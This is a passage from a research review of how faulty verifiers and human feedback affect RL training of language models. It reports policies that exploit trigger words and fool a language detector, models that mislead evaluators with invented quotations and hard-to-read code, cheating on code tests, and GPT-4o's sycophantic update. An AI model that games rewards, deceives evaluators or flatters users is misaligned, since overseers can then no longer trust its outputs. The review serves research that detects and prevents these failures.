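They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 problems, with four rollouts per problem. The researchers chose the difficulty so that both models began with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% with the perfect verifier, which left plenty of room for a faulty one to do worse. In each run they added one kind of error:

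- Random errors. The verifier accepts wrong answers, or rejects correct ones, with a fixed probability of 20% or 50%, whatever the answer looks like.
- Systematic false negatives. The verifier rejects correct answers that have a certain feature, such as a common marker for displayed formulas, or being in English.
- Systematic false positives. The verifier accepts wrong answers that come close to the right number, or any answer that contains a chosen word.

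Because systematic errors depend on the task or the answer, the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them, which it can't do with random errors.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

After training, the researchers tested each model on 500 new problems. These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the verifiers:

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
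| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain the formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With random errors and systematic false negatives, the true reward rose more slowly but usually ended near the level that the perfect verifier produced. One exception was OLMo, which finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. It is not known whether more training would have closed the gap.

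The policies learned to avoid the false negatives. When the verifier rejected English, almost no answer earned a reward at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic. This works only if the verifier accepts some correct answers, because a policy can't learn from a topic on which the verifier rejects every answer.

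When the verifier accepted near misses, the true reward rose and then plateaued well below its usual level. By about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly all wrong answers, because the policy had learned to come close. The answers in almost every group then all received the same verdict, so training stalled. The "Certainly" runs also reached a plateau. Qwen's 64.3% may reflect little new skill, because the untrained model's score rose from 20.6% to 53.3% when the researchers sampled its answers less randomly.

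With "python", the true reward collapsed. The same three outcomes appeared when the researchers repeated the main runs with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

Either word guaranteed acceptance, and in principle a policy could add either one to an otherwise correct solution. The difference came from the behaviour that accompanied each word. The policy trained on "Certainly" began its answers with that word and then mostly solved the problem correctly. The policy trained on "python" wrote something resembling a Python program, which was never run, and made up its output. For the problem above, it reported about −33.05 instead of 79.637.

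Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to the rollouts containing the trigger. A positive value means that the trigger tends to appear in better rollouts. In the eight rollouts on the sum of primes, the two correct ones have an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. If a trigger phrase occurs in one correct rollout and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58) / 2 = +0.58. If it occurs only in wrong rollouts, the value is −0.58.

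The researchers then used 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with one OLMo run for each. They had estimated beforehand how often the untrained model used each phrase. Four of the runs show how frequency and conditional advantage combine:

| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
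| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" were about equally bad signs, but "reason step by" was more common. It comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt over and over without answering. "Let me verify" disappeared from the answers, probably because ordinary correct solutions were earning the reward more often, and training then went almost as well as with the perfect verifier.

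This explains the general pattern, but it would be risky to use it for precise forecasts, because all 51 phrases occurred in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers and a single run per phrase can be misleading.

The same flaw can affect different models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw had no effect. Accepting near misses had only stalled the other two models, but it made this one collapse at almost every tolerance the researchers tried.

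The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not reliably predict how much its errors would harm the results. In one experiment, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right number. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided range rewards the policy for consistently guessing too high or too low.

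Unreliable triggers were much less harmful. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer ended in total collapse. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word, and training was nearly normal.

### Random errors and the formula for J

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, purely at random. A correct answer then earns a reward 80% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, a difference of 0.7. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse this difference, which statisticians call Youden's index:

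J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. If J is 0, the verifier accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, and if J is negative, it accepts them more often. In a simplified model of GRPO, Rad and colleagues prove that accuracy rises when J is positive, doesn't change systematically when J is 0, and falls when J is negative. As long as J is positive, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not what it eventually learns.

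Each verifier mistake still pushes an answer in the wrong direction. In the eight-rollout example, one mistake gave a wrong answer +1.29 and another gave a correct answer −0.38.

But random mistakes affect different answers each time. With a solve rate of 25% and the error rates above, the verifier accepts 27.5% of all answers, and the rewards have a standard deviation of √(0.275 × 0.725), or 0.447. In large groups the average advantages are then:

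- for a correct answer, (0.8 − 0.275) / 0.447 = +1.18, instead of +1.73 with a perfect verifier
- for a wrong answer, (0.1 − 0.275) / 0.447 = −0.39, instead of −0.58

The advantages still have the right signs and are about two-thirds of their former size. But a wrong answer containing a reliable trigger always gets the same advantage as a correct answer.

J can't explain what happened with "python". That verifier accepted every correct answer, so its false-negative rate was 0. J was therefore 1 minus the false-positive rate and couldn't be negative. Under the theory, training should at worst have stalled, but it collapsed. The theory assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted, whereas this verifier always accepted one kind of wrong answer, which the policy could learn to produce.

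Even for random errors, the claim about the final result assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs. As predicted, accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign of J. But Gupta and Joshi note that with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. So noise lowered the score within the training budget, and J didn't account for its full effect.

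### Why the studies seem to disagree

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports small losses from a noisy verifier, while *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports large ones. But the two teams introduced different kinds of error.

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and reversed the test results at random. In their main experiment, they reversed the results for a whole group of rollouts at once. At noise rates up to 20%, the model scored within 1 percentage point of its score without noise (89.0%, measured mainly by the share of tests passed), though at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The loss was about 2 points at 30% noise, and the best score fell by about 8 points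 at 40% and 30 points at 50%.

Reversing a whole group is a mild error. In the group of eight, it gives the two correct answers −1.73 and the six wrong ones +0.58, but if this happens one time in five, correct answers still average 0.8 × 1.73 − 0.2 × 1.73 = +1.04. Reversing individual rollouts can change which answers look best within the group, and did more harm. At 10% noise, the best score averaged 86.4% with individual reversals and 89.1% with whole-group reversals, though only two runs used individual reversals.

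In the same paper, Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 70.4% and then fell, even though the judge's rewards kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, but the decline looks like reward hacking, which is a reason not to apply the 20% figure to real judges.

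Zhu and Kang studied wrong reference answers, which stay wrong every time the policy attempts the problem. They started with a Qwen model's supposedly wrong answers, which Shao and colleagues had used as labels, and removed the 16.4% that were actually correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining 12,769 problems scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct labels, and no better than when rewarded for any boxed answer. Across five tests, the average score fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

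Suppose the stored answer to the sum of primes is 78. Two of the eight rollouts reach the correct answer, 77, while three reach 78 and three reach other numbers. The three with 78 each get an advantage of +1.29, and the other five, including the two correct ones, get −0.77. On this problem the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Training therefore moves the policy toward 78, as a wrong majority answer would.

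A model also earns rewards easily when the labels match its own mistakes. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones.

Errors made by people had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions to translate into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points more accurate than models trained on the originals. Errors in the test set had also been corrected, so faulty scoring doesn't explain the difference.

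Persistent errors aren't always so harmful. Zhang's leaky MBPP tests accepted the same wrong programs throughout training but barely reduced accuracy. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a model with only about 100,000 parameters to multiply one-digit numbers. For each of 64 problems, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. This kept the error rate constant while the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

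Before training, about 12.8% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each of the 64 problems, this share fell to 2.5% after training. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all of them, the share rose to 16.0% on average, and the model's true accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an answer that is rewarded on one problem but fails on the other 63 becomes less likely overall.

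This account fits both results, since "Python" worked on every arithmetic problem, while a wrong MBPP program usually passes the tests for only one exercise. But the evidence is thin. The ten runs with a fully shared wrong answer ended between 2% and 56%, and Li and colleagues present their account of the conflicting studies as a hypothesis. If it is right, developers should first fix the errors that work across many tasks. In the same experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

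Gupta and Joshi reached a similar conclusion in their October 2026 review of 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, persistent errors that the policy can't trigger at will cause limited or gradual losses, and exploitable false positives can cause a plateau or collapse. These distinctions explain most of the apparent conflicts, but some results don't fit. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached without reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

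That difference between models matters because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several important results rest on a single run. The studies also differed so much in their methods that Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of the effects, not their size.

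### Remedies and the errors they were tested on

Most remedies have evidence against only one kind of error:

| Remedy | Errors in the tests | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the gradient for known error rates | Random errors, rejected formats | Failed on wrong labels that matched the model's own mistakes |
| A second verifier for rejected answers | False negatives in mathematics | Never sees answers that the main verifier wrongly accepts |
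| A trusted verifier on some training steps | Near misses and trigger words | Needed on every second step to prevent collapse |
| Audits of the policy's accepted answers | Cheating on code tests | Needs a reliable but affordable stronger check |

Gradient correction uses the verifier's error rates to undo the average effect of its errors. For the verifier with rates of 0.1 and 0.2, one could count each acceptance as 9/7 and each rejection as −1/7. Correct answers would then average 1 and wrong answers 0, as with a perfect verifier. GRPO's rescaling would cancel this change, so researchers apply the correction after the rescaling. Gupta and Joshi report that one such method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected certain formats, but added only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

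These corrections give the right averages only if the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Zhu and Kang tried a correction on data in which half the labels were wrong, and it brought no consistent improvement even when they supplied the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of these corrections against a false positive that a model could exploit.

A second verifier is a better choice when the main one rejects too many correct answers. *TinyV*, the project that repaired false negatives in mathematics, passes only the rejected answers to a second model with 1.5 billion parameters. This produced the small gain described earlier and made each training step 6% longer. But the second model can also accept wrong answers, and the project didn't report how often it does.

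Egashira and colleagues tested periodically replacing their faulty verifiers with a trusted, perfect one. With the trigger "Certainly", using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to reduce the plateau to a delay in learning. Once every answer begins with "Certainly", the faulty verifier accepts them all, so its steps have almost no effect and the policy learns from the trusted steps. With "python", the faulty steps do harm, so one trusted step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took one in two. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

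In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which facts had decided each case. One faulty verifier checked only whether the facts in the explanation were enough to determine the decision, and the model learned to list about eight facts when three were enough. The model's true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67, while the faulty verifier scored it at 0.94. Training with the exact verifier raised the true reward to 0.87. Developers can also test a verifier for flaws like this before training starts.

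Arunkumar and colleagues had measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two prepared explanations, and whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted which kind of problem would appear, but not how severe. Among verifiers with the same rate of wrong choices, those that scored too high did more damage.

A test before training can miss errors that appear later, because the policy's answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A developer also cannot find such errors from the rewards alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which the verifier accepts exactly the same answers but some are wrong. Training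 produces identical records in both cases, so no analysis of those records can distinguish them. The developer needs some outside information about which answers are correct, and reading even a few of the "python" answers would have provided it.

Checking every answer thoroughly takes a lot of resources, so it matters which answers a developer audits. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with the groups that have the fewest accepted rollouts. In a group of eight, a wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one accepted and +1.29 if it is one of three, so catching it in the first case prevents a larger update in the wrong direction.

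The size of the penalty for detected cheating also matters. Suppose the verifier accepts two rollouts in a group of eight, and both cheated. Lowering their rewards from 1 to 0 gives all eight rollouts the same reward, so the group has no effect on training. Lowering them to −1 reverses the original advantages, giving each cheating rollout −1.73 and each of the others +0.58, which makes the cheating less likely.

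Li and colleagues tested this on LeetCode programming problems, starting with a Qwen model that already cheated in about a quarter of its rollouts. When the method audited up to a third of accepted rollouts, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps. Auditing groups in random order, with the same penalty and limit, left cheating between 36% and 52%. The method also worked with a smaller Qwen model on Countdown-Code, where it used 28% as many checks as auditing every accepted rollout and kept accuracy on new problems within about two points of the full audit's. These runs lasted only 40 steps, and the researchers assumed that the stronger verifier was reliable, though a policy that learned to fool both verifiers would pass the audit.

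## Human approval and correctness: a 2024 study and its reanalysis

A policy can learn to exploit errors in human approval, as it can with a faulty verifier. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported observing this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (This is a different Wen from the first author of the CoT-Pass@K study.) A reanalysis later found serious faults in the training code, so the study is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than its title suggests.

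### Approval after three or ten minutes

The study used two kinds of task with known answers. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question about it, and had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, the model had to write a Python program that passed every test for a problem, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

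Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with three different rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned to imitate people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own questions.
- For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise.

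The programming reward contains no human labels because the researchers didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checking a program wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers used two easy tests to imitate them. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. It is a reasonable imitation of a hurried human check, but it is also RLVR with tests that many incorrect programs can pass.

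People then judged the models' work on 250 questions from each dataset, without knowing whether it came from before or after training. For reading, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Training reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, % | Wrong answers approved, % |
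|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. (The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

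Carelessness doesn't explain the increase. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors with the trained model.

In the reading task, the trained models invented more plausible quotations and statistics. They also argued consistently for one answer, while the starting model sometimes argued for both. In the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own few tests. One evaluator accepted a program that passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find because the code was clearly structured.

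As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. After this training, the models answered correctly more often, and evaluators mistook their wrong answers for correct ones far less often.

### Stories cut to 482 tokens

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026 blog track), report two major faults in the reading experiments, which they found while trying to build on this work. First, the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of its length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. Second, the reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story.

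The policy therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. That left little to reward except how convincing the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the setting that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced the original Llama 2 policy with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and required the policy to reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%.

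A further run kept the new model and prompt but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model that couldn't see them. Correctness stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But correctness no longer fell as the reward rose, so there was no reward hacking as the critics define it here. In their summary, the critics attribute all of the reward hacking to the missing information. This run contradicts that, because the hacking disappeared while the information was still missing. The new model or the new prompt probably stopped it, but the critics didn't test the two separately.

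The critics had limited computing power (each run took eight high-end processors about three days), and they didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model or on the programming task. They did find that the original study's code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In an earlier version of the critique, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

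They also didn't repeat the human evaluation. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still be very persuasive when it is wrong, so we don't know whether the corrected training would mislead people. They do accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately used flawed reward models. They had withheld the story to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. They added that popular training software often truncates its inputs, and that they had never prompted a model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

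The reply has some merit, since reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes and the evaluators had three. But a person with the passage at hand can at least look up a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. The paper also presented its training as standard RLHF without mentioning either restriction. The reading results therefore show that a policy can mislead people when its reward couldn't detect its errors, but they are little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a policy. The programming result is more reliable, but it came from a weak automatic check.

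### People who disagree with themselves

Labellers can agree with one another and still be wrong, although their agreement is the usual measure of the quality of preference data. The programming evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another's but only 0.49 with whether the programs were correct. Evaluators who all try a few simple inputs will tend to miss the same bugs.

People also change their minds about which answer they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of personalised answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If each person has a settled preference and each label independently matches it with probability q, the two labels agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals 0.68 when q is 0.8, so on this simple model one label in five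 is wrong. The sample is small, and many of the pairs may have been close. Choices marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers kept only the "much better" ones for testing reward models.

A program that compares an answer with 77 gives the same verdict every time, so it is more consistent than a person. But if the correct answer is 77 and the stored answer is mistakenly 78, the program will reject every correct answer. Some disagreement between people is legitimate. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that it can reflect an ambiguous question or different values, in which case a majority vote hides a reasonable minority view.

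Random disagreement may matter less than it seems, because random errors should partly average out when a reward model learns from many labels, as they do in RLVR, while systematic errors do not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for long answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common sources of error in preference data.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared scores that the same person had given to identical or very similar items in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and found that 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether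 Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, which is easier to understand because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the labels too permissive. Part of the pattern could arise simply because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model, and they accept that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better.

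### The limits of a reward model

Even with consistent labels, training can lead a policy to produce answers that the reward model overrates. The standard experiment on this problem, called reward-model over-optimization, is by Gao and colleagues (2023). They replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model, trained a second reward model on its choices, and then trained a policy against the second model. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then levelled off or fell beyond a certain divergence.

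Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the effect of the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, they found that the best achievable improvement in the gold score grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

If a developer increases the data from 1,000 comparisons to a million, the logarithm doubles from 6.9 to 13.8. The possible improvement then grows by a factor of √2, or about 41%, but only if the policy can also drift further. If K is already larger than log M, extra drift brings no benefit and risks over-optimization.

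The formula fitted very well when Aouad and colleagues tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons. But the gold model is itself a reward model, so neither experiment measures how far real people's opinions of the answers would fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model, also deteriorates in a similar way as the policy drifts.

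A perfect verifier can't cause this kind of decline in the property it checks, because its reward is the same as the true reward, but a faulty verifier can, as the "python" runs showed. A reward model is more likely to cause it because it is slightly wrong about almost every answer, often in ways that depend on length or style. An arithmetic checker has fewer flaws, and a developer can fix them one at a time.

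### GPT-4o's flattering update

On 28 April 2025, three days after it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it had made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

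The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company calls this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, but none of its tests checked specifically for flattery. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that came from rewarding approval.

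The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that approval can reward the wrong behaviour in a widely used product. But it concerns users rating answers to their own questions, whereas most preference data come from labellers who follow instructions. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction, so the episode doesn't support the claim that standard RLHF misleads people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also acknowledges that no single default personality can suit all of ChatGPT's users, who then numbered 500 million a week, and better labels wouldn't solve that problem.

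### What a correctness check leaves out

Checking final answers wouldn't have prevented the flattery. OpenAI lists correctness among the factors in its rewards, but a model can give the right answer and still praise a foolish plan. A solution to the sum of primes that gives 77 as its final answer would get the full reward even if it insulted the reader and digressed into football. A working program for stealing passwords could also pass all its tests.

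Human comparisons can cover these qualities. Liu and colleagues note that safety, politeness and tone are hard to express as one correct response, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A person can also notice a fault that nobody thought to test for or include in a rubric.

In control runs, Wen and colleagues rewarded models only for correctness. In the reading task, the model's explanations earned no reward and were so unconvincing that evaluators often chose "unsure". In the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. The results probably differed because the program that people inspect is also the answer that earns the reward, while in the reading task the argument is separate from the rewarded answer letter.

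### Why guessing pays

A reward of 1 or 0 also favors guessing over answering "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p, while "I don't know" always gets 0, so guessing has the higher average reward whenever p is above zero.

Suppose that two of eight rollouts on the sum of primes are right, four are wrong and two say "I don't know". GRPO gives each of the last six the same advantage, −0.58, so training discourages the honest answers as strongly as the wrong ones. If a wrong answer instead costs 1 point, the rewards are 1, −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The advantages are then:

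- +1.51 for a right answer
- −0.90 for a wrong answer
- +0.30 for "I don't know"

With this penalty, guessing earns a positive average reward only if the policy is more than 50% likely to be right. A larger penalty raises the threshold. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the average reward for guessing is p − 3(1 − p), where p is the probability of being right, and this is positive only when p is above 75%. However, a policy usually gets hard problems wrong early in training, so it could learn to give up on problems that it would otherwise have learned to solve.

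People respond to such incentives too. Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators $2 for answering "unsure". For a verdict given with full confidence, they paid $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong. An evaluator who had no idea could expect $5 on average by guessing with full confidence. The researchers chose these payments to discourage "unsure", and warn against treating the stated confidence levels as true probabilities. The payments were the same for both models, so they don't explain why errors increased after training.

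RLCR, a method from 2025, asks the policy for an answer and a confidence level q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have used since 1950. If the policy is right a quarter of the time and states a confidence of 25%, its average penalty is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.19, and its average reward is 0.06. If it claims 100%, its average penalty is 0.75 and its average reward is −0.50. In general, the policy gets the highest average reward, p², by stating its true probability p of being right. It can therefore raise its average reward by becoming more accurate, but not by exaggerating its confidence.

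RLCR's developers reported that it improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, without reducing accuracy. The policy still attempts every problem, which avoids the main drawback of rewarding "I don't know". But the method depends on the verifier being right. A policy trained with the checker that accepted any answer containing "python" would learn to write "python" and report 100% confidence.

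### Combining checks with preferences

The simplest way to use both kinds of reward is to add them. Lambert and colleagues tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward while developing Tülu 3, but the verifiable reward worked better alone, and the scores seemed mainly to add noise. DeepSeek used preference rewards only at the end of DeepSeek-R1's training.

Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, rank the answers instead. Their method puts every answer that the verifier accepts above every answer that it rejects, and uses a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, to order the answers within each group. It then turns the ranks into evenly spaced advantages:

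advantage = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4 / (G − 1), where G is the number of rollouts

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different combinations of the two signals. These are the average scores on seven mathematics tests, in per cent:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 28.0 |
| Correctness alone, with GRPO | 37.4 |
| Step scores alone, by rank | 37.1 |
| Sum with equal weights | 37.5 |
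| Sum with 80% of the weight on correctness | 39.5 |
| G3PO | 42.1 |

G3PO also did better than correctness alone on medical questions (65.2% against 62.7%) and on judging the risk of bias in clinical trials (59.5% against 57.7%).

Pronesti and colleagues attribute the lead over weighted sums to the strict priority of the verifier, but that can't be the whole explanation. By their own calculation, a sum with 80% of the weight on correctness also puts every correct answer first, provided the step scores lie between 0 and 1. The remaining 2.6 points may come from the even spacing of the advantages, or partly from chance, since each mathematics result comes from one training run. The starting model is also the one that improved with random rewards. G3PO did beat correctness alone on the 2026 AIME exam, which is newer than the model, but only by 6.5% to 4.2%.

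One drawback of the even spacing is that training also makes some wrong rollouts more likely. In the usual group of eight with two correct rollouts, the correct ones get +2.00 and +1.43, but the two best-scoring wrong ones get +0.86 and +0.29. If all eight are wrong, the best-scoring one still gets +2.00. GRPO would learn nothing from such a group, but G3PO trains the model toward the wrong answers that the reward model scores highest.

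The same weakness appeared when Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times as long. With correctness ranked first, the average step score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and the answers became almost twice as long, while accuracy slipped from 78.1% to 77.6%. When they simply added the two rewards, the step score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. Ranking by correctness first therefore reduced the harm from over-optimization but did not prevent it.

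The step scores come from a model that judges reasoning, so these results don't show whether the same ranking would work for tone or harm. In G3PO, a step score also can't override the verifier. If the verifier rejects a correct answer because of its notation, that answer ranks below every accepted one, however good its reasoning. In a weighted sum, a high step score could partly make up for the mistake.

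## Which tasks can be checked by a program

Every verifier described so far compares the policy's answer with something that a person or a program prepared, such as a stored number, a set of tests or a list of criteria. Whatever the preparation left out goes unchecked. The main cases compare as follows:

| Task | What the verifier compares | What it leaves unchecked | Usual error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
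| Mathematics with known answers | The final answer with a stored one | The working | Rejects correct answers in unfamiliar notation | Very low once someone has written the problem and its answer |
| Generated puzzles | The answer with the puzzle's rules | Whether the puzzle was worth practising | Either way, but one bug affects every puzzle from the same generator | Almost nothing once the generator exists |
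| Computer tasks | Files and settings with the requested result | Anything outside the inspected files and settings | Accepts lookalikes, such as an empty file with the right name | A running computer for each attempt |
| Software repairs | Test results with the expected ones | Inputs that no test tries | Accepts partial repairs, and rejects correct ones that use other names | From under 3 cents to about $20 to build a task, plus a test run per attempt |
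| Lean proofs | Each step with the rules of logic | Whether the formal statement matches the original problem | Very rarely accepts a faulty proof, but may accept a proof of the wrong statement | In AlphaProof, about two minutes of one chip's time to translate each statement |
| Dafny programs | The program with its specification, for every input | Anything the specification omits | Rejects correct programs that the solver can't prove | A specification for each task, plus a solver run per attempt |
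| Answers graded with rubrics | The answer with a list of criteria, as a model judges it | Mistakes that nobody listed | Accepts too much | A model call to write the rubric and at least one more per answer |

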